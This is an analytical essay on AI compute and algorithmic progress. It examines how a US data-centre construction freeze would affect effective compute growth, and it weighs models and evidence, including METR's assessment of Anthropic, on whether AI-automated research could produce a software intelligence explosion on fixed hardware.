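Chip sales add to the stock of installed capacity. Sales grew about sixfold in 2023, after ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out, and that surge raises the stock's average annual growth since 2022 to 3.3-fold. In the latest year the stock grew 2.6-fold, close to the current growth in sales, so a tenfold algorithmic gain now equals about two and a half years of growth in the world's hardware. Epoch AI sees some signs that sales growth has slowed further, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

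The 2.6× and 4.6× figures describe the same chips over the same year. The first counts arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. The second, from Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, measures how much work the chips can do when running AI agents. That work also depends on memory and on the links between chips, so Li (2026) includes both in a new index, described in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*. Dividing a training gain by the growth in agent capacity therefore compares operations with a quantity that can rise without any more operations.

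The compute used in training runs grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6, which is faster than the world's hardware is growing. Developers have used more chips at once, trained for longer and bought better chips. The fivefold rate already includes falling hardware prices, because training costs rise 3.5-fold a year and chip performance per dollar rises 1.49-fold, which multiply to about 5.2. Multiplying the fivefold rate by 1.49 would count better chips twice.

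The compute used in training runs cannot grow faster than the world's supply indefinitely. If a run used 5% of all AI chips, and the compute used by later runs grew fivefold a year while the world's total grew 2.5-fold, a run would need every chip in a little over four years, unless runs also lasted longer. Epoch AI similarly argues that the leading developers' growth would eventually require the whole build-out to accelerate. It thinks that would take dramatic economic changes, since capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

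### Where machines and algorithms stop being interchangeable

Suppose a tenth of a job's steps must run one after another, while the rest divides perfectly among machines. With K times the hardware, the job takes 0.1 + 0.9/K of its original time. Matching an algorithm that speeds up every step threefold then takes about 3.9 times the hardware instead of three. Matching a fivefold gain takes nine times the hardware, and no amount of hardware can match a tenfold gain. The fleet-share formula therefore understates the algorithm's value, but only if this one job has to finish sooner. An owner with thousands of separate jobs can use the extra hardware to run more of them at once.

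An algorithmic gain can save less than the formula suggests if memory is the bottleneck. A chip can do arithmetic while it fetches the next numbers from memory, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. If the arithmetic takes 10 milliseconds and the fetching takes 15, halving the number of operations is a twofold gain in FLOP but saves no time. Halving the data fetched instead would shorten the step to 10 milliseconds with the same number of operations.

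Several sites are also less useful than one large site for a single training run, because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Huxiu's *当美国无法建设数据中心，会对AI产生怎样的冲击* (2026), a Chinese news article about how AI would fare if the United States could not build data centres, describes a simulation in which network delays between sites tens to hundreds of kilometres apart left much of their computing power idle. Google has trained Gemini across several locations, and its DiLoCo method reduces how much the sites need to communicate. But according to Huxiu, the method's inventors accept that it can only supplement very large sites for now. An algorithm that cuts a run's operations to a third avoids the problem, because the run still fits on one site.

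A company can copy a program to all its sites at almost no cost, while a new building adds capacity in only one place. In January 2026, The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the power needs of the world's AI chips at over 10 GW. A threefold gain on 30% of all that work would be worth 2.5 GW, more than ten times its value at Colossus 2 alone. Programmers may have to adapt the code for different chips, and the gain would be smaller at sites that do less of the affected work. Competitors can also copy a published algorithm, so the company that publishes it loses its advantage over them, whereas it would keep the advantage from a new building.

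Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, although capacity often arrives in stages. Its records show no computing capacity at Colossus 2 in February 2025, about 280,000 H100-equivalents that October and 560,000 the following April. Chips can also be scarce. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) identify high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, as the bottleneck in producing them. A better scheduler is useful as soon as it is installed, years before an equivalent data centre could be finished. A better training method takes longer to be useful, because the developer has to train a new model with it.

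### When computation gets cheaper, people may buy more

A threefold algorithmic gain can let one data centre do the work of three, but that does not necessarily mean two fewer will be built, because demand may also grow. If each result takes a third of the compute and users buy twice as many results, total compute use falls by a third. If they buy five times as many, it rises by two-thirds.

This became a public argument in early 2025, after DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute of comparable models. Some commentators predicted that AI companies would need fewer chips. Others cited the Jevons paradox, in which more efficient use of a resource increases total consumption. Epoch AI argued that spending would rise, but rejected the paradox as a general law. Economists dispute whether the paradox applies to modern energy markets, and most studies find that greater efficiency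 reduces energy use overall. More efficient cars have mostly cut costs without increasing total fuel use, though greater efficiency has often increased water use.

The essay gives two reasons specific to AI. The performance effect makes large training runs more worthwhile, though distillation has little of this effect. Cheaper AI services can also replace other things that companies pay for, especially human labour.

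The essay's historical evidence is that spending on AI compute rose more than a thousandfold while algorithms improved quickly. This shows that efficiency gains do not have to reduce spending, but it does not show that the gains caused the increase. Investors might have spent as much for other reasons, such as the success of chatbots.

The history of general computing shows that past growth in spending may not continue. The share of GDP spent on computers rose from almost nothing in 1959 to about 1% in 2000, then fell, although computation kept getting cheaper. The essay suggests that people eventually had the devices they needed. The same could happen to AI if it stalls at the level of chatbots. But if AI could do most human work, companies would have reason to spend on compute what they now spend on wages. In the United States, that would be a hundredfold increase, from about 0.6% of GDP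 on all computing hardware to about 60%.

Demand shows little sign of saturation so far. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) found that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of hardware to produce them. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. For now, companies would probably use any machines that a better algorithm freed.

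### What a construction freeze would do to effective compute

Several US states paused approvals for large data centres in 2026 or considered doing so. Huxiu's article describes an extreme version of this, in which no US project goes ahead unless it has already broken ground. It assumes that projects under construction are finished, chips remain available and no projects move abroad. US data-centre capacity, including sites that do no AI work, would then rise from about 60 GW to 120–150 GW around 2028 and stop there.

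Huxiu estimates that the yearly growth in effective compute would fall from 12–15 times to about 6, based on these factors:

| Factor | Without a freeze | Once power stops growing |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical power used for training | 2.2–2.9 | 1 |
| Computation per unit of power | About 2 | About 2 |
| Physical compute for training | 4–5 | 2 |
| Algorithms | 3 | 3 |
| Effective compute | 12–15 | 6 |

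The multiplication is right, but the 2 for growth in computation per unit of power is doubtful. Huxiu gets it by dividing the growth in training compute by the growth in power. The result could be anywhere from 1.4 to 2.3, depending on which ends of those ranges are used, and part of it comes from longer training runs, which do not make chips more efficient. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides a more direct check, with data on 500 systems from 2019 to 2025. Performance doubled every nine months, or grew 2.5-fold a year, while power needs doubled every year. Performance per watt therefore rose only about 1.26-fold a year, and with threefold algorithmic progress, effective compute would grow 3.8-fold.

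Recent chips could justify a higher figure, at least for running models. Nvidia measured its own Vera Rubin system producing up to 30 times as many tokens per megawatt as the earlier GB300 on coding work by AI agents (Koparkar, 2026, *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*). Huxiu cites a tenfold improvement over the GB200 in a test by CoreWeave, a cloud company, on a different model. Neither result measures training, and the factor varies with the workload.

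Better chips also help only once they are installed. If a data centre's power supply is fixed, its owner has to remove old chips to make room for new ones. If the new chips are twice as efficient and replace those using a third of the site's power, computing capacity rises by only a third. Huxiu acknowledges that changes to power and cooling equipment could reduce the benefit further.

Power might not limit the largest training runs until after 2028. Huxiu says these runs now use just over 100 MW, and Epoch AI expects Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which is under construction, to reach 2,263 MW in 2028. If the power used by a single run kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would take about three and a half years to reach the site's full capacity. However, Microsoft would have to take that power from other work, and Huxiu cites a Deloitte forecast that running trained models will use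 about two-thirds of AI compute in 2026.

The starting figure of 12–15 may be too high for a long-run comparison, because it relies on training runs growing faster than the world's hardware. Using the supercomputer trend for both cases gives growth of 7.6 times a year without a freeze and 3.8 times with one.

| Assumptions | Without a freeze | With a freeze |
|---|---|---|
| Huxiu's main estimate | 12–15 | 6 |
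| Huxiu's alternative, with algorithms improving tenfold a year | 40–50 | 20 |
| Huxiu's main estimate, but 1.26 for computation per unit of power | 12–15 | 3.8 |
| Supercomputer trend, with algorithms improving threefold | 7.6 | 3.8 |

All these estimates assume that algorithms would improve as fast after the freeze as before, although research uses compute. They also leave out hardware in other countries. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of global AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, which leaves more than a quarter elsewhere. Companies facing a freeze would also have a strong reason to build abroad.

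Huxiu concludes that a freeze would reduce the growth factor to 40–50% of its former value whether algorithms improve threefold or tenfold a year, because the algorithmic factor is the same with or without a freeze and cancels out. Faster algorithmic progress does shorten the delay. In Huxiu's main estimate, a thousandfold increase in effective compute takes 2.6 to 2.8 years without a freeze and 3.9 years with one, which is 39–51% longer. With tenfold algorithmic progress, the same increase takes 1.8 to 1.9 years without a freeze and 2.3 with one, or 23–31% longer. If computation per unit of power grows only 1.26-fold and algorithms improve threefold, the thousandfold increase takes 5.2 years after a freeze, about twice as long as without one.

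## Forecasting AI progress when hardware is fixed

Huxiu's estimates for a construction freeze assume that algorithms would keep improving threefold each year after building stopped. Past improvement came from a fast-growing research effort, with more staff and more chips for experiments, so the rate might fall during a freeze. But AI systems now do part of the research. If better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, research effort could keep growing without new data centres, and progress might even speed up. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson examine this possibility, which they call a software intelligence explosion, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

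### The research equation

Most forecasts of this kind start from an equation that economists use for the growth of ideas:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × R^λ

A is algorithmic efficiency, and R is research input, such as the number of researchers. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work: when it is below 1, doubling the researchers less than doubles the pace. β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. (A full version also has a constant that depends on the units.) Dividing both sides by A gives

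growth rate of A = R^λ ÷ A^β

More research raises the growth rate, and past success lowers it, because researchers have already found the easier ideas. The rate stays constant only if R^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λ times the growth rate of R equals β times the growth rate of A. Rearranging gives the returns to research:

r = λ ÷ β = (growth rate of A) ÷ (growth rate of R)

This is useful because nobody can observe λ and β separately, as Tadepalli points out, but people can estimate the growth rates of efficiency and research input. These rates are logarithmic, so if efficiency triples each year while research input grows 2.5-fold, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 2.5, or 1.2. Each doubling of research input then goes with 1.2 doublings of efficiency.

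Suppose research input stops growing and people still do all the research. With r at 1.2 and λ at 1, efficiency rises 2.2-fold in the first year instead of threefold, and about 8-fold over five years instead of 243-fold. A forecast that keeps the threefold rate during a hardware freeze therefore assumes that something else will supply the missing research.

AI researchers could supply it. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the standard way to model them, in which the amount of AI labour is C × A, the compute available for research multiplied by the efficiency of the AI systems running on it. Putting C × A in place of R gives

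growth rate of A = C^λ × A^(λ−β)

With C fixed, the growth rate rises with A if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r is greater than 1. If r is less than 1, each improvement makes the next one take longer.

Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a toy example. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. Suppose the second doubling takes six papers and the third takes 18. The second then takes two researchers three months, and the third takes four researchers 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, it is finished in 1.5 months, and each later doubling takes 75% as long as the one before. All the doublings together then take eight months, at which point the formula gives infinite efficiency. Physical limits would end the process before then, but perhaps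 only after an enormous gain.

When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The figures in the table are for a first doubling that takes a month.

| r | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for ten doublings (a gain of about 1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 64 months | 14 years |
| 0.8 | 4.8 months | 2 years |
| 1.0 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
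| 2.5 | 17 hours | 2.9 months |

Progress can be fast even when r is below 1. At 0.8, a thousandfold gain takes two years, less than the 2.6 to 2.8 years that Huxiu allows for a thousandfold rise in effective compute if construction continues. The result depends heavily on the starting pace. Eth and Davidson estimate that efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that AI systems able to do all the research would cut this to a month or two. If the first doubling still took six months, every time in the table would be six times as long.

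The equation also treats improvement as continuous, but developers often have to train a new model before they can use a new method. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that growth cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time for one trip around the loop shrinks towards zero. If each generation takes three months, there are only four a year, however much each one improves on the last. Eth and Davidson reply that developers can use part of each gain to shorten training, so training time would delay an explosion but not prevent it. With a 30-fold gain in training efficiency, they could cut a two-month run to a third of its length and still have a tenfold gain left for a better model.

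### How easily the verdict changes

The example's value of 1.2 is close to the threshold of 1, so small changes to the inputs can reverse the forecast. Research input grows 2.5-fold a year in every row.

| Efficiency growth per year | r |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 0.76 |
| 3 times, less a third of the logarithmic gain | 0.8 |
| 2.5 times | 1.0 |
| 3 times | 1.2 |
| 10 times | 2.5 |
| 50 times | 4.3 |

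Anson Ho's 80% range for current progress runs from 2 to 50, and his best guess is 10. The second row allows for gains that depend on scale. If a third of the logarithmic gain appeared only because training runs were getting larger, growth on fixed chips would have been 2.1 times a year instead of 3, and the forecast changes from accelerating progress to slowing progress.

Even the small correction Davidson expects can matter. In his invented example, holding compute fixed lowers the yearly gain from about threefold to 2.5-fold, which reduces r from 1.2 to exactly 1.0. The correction makes little difference only if progress is much faster than threefold a year. Starting from a tenfold gain, the same proportional cut leaves r at 2.1.

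Research input is hard to measure too. Tadepalli uses the growth in staff at leading AI companies, which he estimates at about 2.4-fold a year, with a range of roughly 1.9 to 3.2. If efficiency grows threefold a year, r is 1.7 at the low end of that range and 0.96 at the high end. Headcounts also include people who do no research, and they don't show whether the newest recruits are as productive as the first.

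The ratio equals r only if growth has been steady. AI companies hired very quickly after ChatGPT came out. If progress is still speeding up in response, the ratio is lower than r, because the full effect of the larger staff has yet to appear.

Tadepalli's own estimate of r is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. He relies mainly on how fast the cost of running models has fallen, since that determines how many AI researchers a fixed stock of chips can support. He adds a second condition, that AI must take over the remaining human tasks quickly enough to keep them from holding up everything else. The ratio for this condition is 3.45, but its interval of 0.60 to 8.22, like the interval for r, extends below 1, where the condition fails. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations.

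He warns against treating the 49% as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The breakdown by rate of efficiency growth is more informative. An explosion occurred in none of the simulations with the slowest fifth of growth rates and in 85% of those with the fastest fifth. Knowing that rate exactly would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

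Other fields have longer records. Eth and Davidson list central estimates of r from Epoch AI: 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition and 3.5 for satisfiability solvers. For algorithms in general they get about 4, by dividing a 28% yearly improvement by roughly 7% yearly growth in the number of programmers and computer science graduates. They advise taking this with "an especially large grain of salt". The estimate also warrants caution because it depends on problem size. The 28% is Sherry and Thompson's median for problems of size one billion. The median is 15% at a size of one million, which would make r about 2, and 6% at one thousand, which would make r slightly less than 1.

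Eth and Davidson's best guess is that r for AI is about 1 to 4. This is higher than most measured values because they allow for post-training and new abilities, each of which they think could double r. They then lower the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world with fixed hardware. Both adjustments are judgements, and together they matter more than the differences between most of the measurements. In later work with Tom Houlden, which Tadepalli cites, Davidson puts r at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

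### Experiments need chips

Researchers have to test their ideas, and in AI this takes compute. Suppose that labour and experiment compute count equally, so that

R = √(labour × experiment compute)

When hardware is fixed, AI labour grows in proportion to A but experiment compute stays constant. R then grows only as √A, and an explosion requires λ ÷ 2 to be greater than β. This in effect halves r, from 1.2 to 0.6. If λ is 1 and the first doubling takes a month, each later doubling takes 26% longer than the last, so a thousandfold gain takes almost three years instead of about six months. (The earlier table gives 14 years for an r of 0.6 because it assumes ideas get harder to find twice as quickly.) If efficiency has been growing tenfold a year, the halved r is 1.25, which is still above 1, so an explosion still occurs.

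The estimate of 0.6 may even be too high, because it is based on the assumption that experiment compute has also been growing 2.5-fold a year. If staff grew 2.5-fold but experiment compute grew fourfold, the combined input grew about 3.2-fold. The same threefold gain in efficiency would then imply an r of 0.95 before halving and 0.48 after.

An optimist can answer that better algorithms make experiments need less compute. Eth and Davidson imagine an improvement that lets any researcher with a laptop train a system the size of GPT-3, and so run experiments at that size. If the number of useful experiments grows in proportion to A, R does too, and r returns to 1.2.

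*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) describes a case in which better algorithms don't let researchers run more useful tests on fixed hardware. If researchers need to test ideas at close to the size of their company's largest model, the number of tests they can run is research compute divided by the compute of one large training run. Better algorithms make both quantities more effective by the same factor, so the number of tests doesn't change. An experiment on a GPT-3-level model takes less compute than before, but by then the company wants to know what works on a far more capable model.

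How much this matters depends on how easily researchers' labour can replace the compute used for experiments, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution, σ. A higher σ means easier substitution, and the formula with equal weights above has a σ of 1. The next table shows how much research input rises when labour grows and experiment compute does not, again with equal weights at the start.

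| Labour multiplied by | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

When σ is greater than 1, the shortage of experiments eventually stops mattering, and the original condition that r be greater than 1 applies. When σ is less than 1, research input cannot rise above a ceiling, here twice its starting level, however many AI researchers are added. An explosion would then be possible only if ideas became easier to find as efficiency rose. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed staff of human researchers would then be enough to cause one.

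The estimate of σ, the elasticity of substitution between research compute and labour, uses 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in those years. If companies responded by raising research compute per employee proportionally more than its relative price fell, the two inputs are good substitutes. The resulting estimate is 2.58, high enough that an intelligence explosion remains possible with fixed hardware.

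Whitfill and Wu then repeated the calculation with the number of near-frontier experiments in place of raw compute. Each such experiment needed more compute over time because training runs were growing, and they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that labour cannot replace experiments. The same data therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on whether an experiment has to be large.

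The data are too weak to show which estimate is right. The four companies do not publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu set it at a third of training compute for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption makes the number of frontier experiments constant, so the second estimate depends entirely on how headcounts changed. The first estimate is also uncertain. When they calculated compute prices differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

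In practice, much depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute, which Eth and Davidson take as a good sign. In Whitfill and Wu's model, being able to learn from runs a thousand times smaller multiplies the number of useful experiments by a thousand, but only once, so it doesn't remove the bottleneck. The benefit would be lasting if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating. But some of the most valuable inventions, such as the Transformer, produce much larger gains at large scale than researchers would expect from small tests.

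### Hanson's question

The economist Robin Hanson raised a broader version of this problem on his blog, Overcoming Bias. He asked why algorithms seemed to have improved at roughly the same rate as computer hardware, which had become about a million times cheaper in four decades, when the two are developed so differently. Large companies make chips in huge factories, while small groups of specialists who copy one another make most algorithms.

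Hanson considered several common causes of progress in hardware and algorithms. Digital technologies might generally improve quickly, but many have not. Better programming tools might speed up both fields, though people who describe either field seldom give tools much credit. The explanation he developed furthest is that hardware progress drives algorithmic progress. There may always be plenty of decent ideas for better algorithms, most of which are hard to explore until computers become fast enough. He later added that people may already know of better methods that carry too much overhead for small machines. Faster hardware also lets people tackle problems above an algorithm's crossover size, the point beyond which it outperforms the older method.

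If Hanson is right, algorithmic progress should slow down when hardware does, and self-improving software is less likely to make huge gains. He also predicted that algorithms that can do many calculations side by side should keep improving while others slow down, because chips could still do more and more calculations at once but were no longer getting much faster at calculations whose steps must follow one another. The Transformer's replacement of the LSTM fits this prediction, since only the Transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once. This is only one case, though a very important one.

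The match between algorithmic and hardware gains is weaker than it looked. Part of Hanson's evidence was the 43,000-fold algorithmic gain on the production-planning model, which is a poor guide to algorithms in general. Sherry and Thompson found that some families of algorithms improved far more than hardware while nearly half hardly improved, although the same computers were available for all of them. Hardware growth therefore can't be sufficient for algorithmic progress, but it may still be necessary for much of it. Rising investment could also have increased both hardware growth and algorithmic progress.

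In the Epoch AI essay, Anson Ho makes the argument for AI most directly. His best guess of tenfold yearly progress would raise most published values of r several-fold, because they rely on an older figure of threefold. But he thinks those values are much too high, because the models behind them attribute efficiency gains to research effort, sometimes combined with experiment compute, and none of them treats larger training runs as a separate source of gains. If a few inventions such as the Transformer became thousands of times more valuable just because training runs grew, the models wrongly attribute those gains to later research. With fixed hardware, those gains would disappear from the numerator of r.

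Ho sees two ways around this. AI researchers might find many improvements that work equally well at any scale, or a few whose gains are already very large at today's scale. He suspects both are hard, since people would otherwise have found them. Better data might be an easier route, because a developer can build better training exercises without a larger training run. He leans against an explosion, but puts the chance of a 100,000-fold improvement in software within a year at about 15%.

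Ramez Naam, whose earlier argument about the difficulty of designing intelligence Gwern criticised, is more sceptical in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026). He accepts that AI already helps to improve itself, but calculates that this loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That puts its present strength at 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 is self-sustaining, well below the 0.6 in the example with equal weights. He argues that progress has already needed exponentially more resources to keep its pace, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain that pace. He adds that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

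### The case for getting round the bottleneck

Eth and Davidson's best argument starts with the number of AI systems that could do research. Training a model takes far more compute than running one copy of it. They estimated in 2025 that a company with enough chips to train a leading model could then use them to run hundreds of thousands of copies, rising to many millions within a few years. If each copy matched a top human researcher, research labour would increase by several orders of magnitude almost as soon as the first such system was ready. They acknowledge that the first ones might need thousands of seconds of computation to match one second of human thought, so ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. But efficiency gains would then reduce the computation needed.

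With so much labour, companies would also use their experiment compute differently. AI researchers could look for bugs before a run starts, watch every run and stop it as soon as the result is clear, and compare each result with everything already known. They could concentrate on prompting, fine-tuning and the software around a model, where tests need little compute. Historical data are weak evidence of how well this would work, because companies with rapidly growing supplies of chips had less reason to save compute. Cunningham and colleagues make a similar point about algorithms designed for ever larger training runs.

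Both sides are partly arguing about different quantities. The equation with C × A counts only how many AI researchers the chips can run, not how clever each one is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore calls it a model of a labour explosion and something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also make themselves more intelligent. Tadepalli's objection to counting researchers this way suggests that the model may instead overestimate progress, because it assumes that enough first-year students can replace any brilliant scientist, which is hard to believe of AI research.

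The data that would settle the matter are inside AI companies, as Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) notes.

### Evidence from Anthropic

In late 2026, METR staff spent 11 weeks at one of those companies, Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute and staffing. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

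The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR would not be surprised if the true speed-up were closer to 1.3 or 3.

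METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though it calls this judgement very uncertain and thinks other causes mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year. However, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, the part most relevant to fixed hardware.

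Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence has several plausible interpretations. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the two most important points, how much AI contributed and whether anything is about to slow progress down. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR does not accept payment for such work, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

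Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates how much faster algorithms would have to improve to double the pace of effective compute growth if hardware growth stayed the same. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material. If effective compute used to grow 12-fold a year, fourfold from hardware and threefold from algorithms, doubling that pace on a logarithmic scale would mean 144-fold growth a year. With hardware still contributing a factor of 4, algorithms would have to contribute a factor of 36, which is 3.3 times their former logarithmic pace. If algorithms had been contributing a factor of 10 instead of 3, they would have to improve 2.6 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.

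She then assumes that labour and experiment compute have equal weights and a σ of 1. Making research 2 to 3 times as fast with labour alone then takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, the square of the speed-up. Because faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, she raises her estimate to about 10 times, close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff informally report. With a σ of 2, the same speed-up would take only 3.3 to 6 times as much labour before that adjustment. With a σ of 0.5, no amount of extra labour could more than double research input, so a threefold speed-up would be impossible. METR's central finding therefore counts against a σ as low as 0.5, if its attribution to AI is right. A speed-up of 1.3 times would be compatible with all three values.

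Even a confirmed doubling of the pace would not show that r is greater than 1, because Anthropic's chip supply grew throughout the period, so its researchers could run more and larger experiments each month. A single rise in pace is also not enough, because an explosion requires the pace to keep rising on the same hardware. Progress may be easier to speed up on well-specified tasks than on work with no clear right answer.
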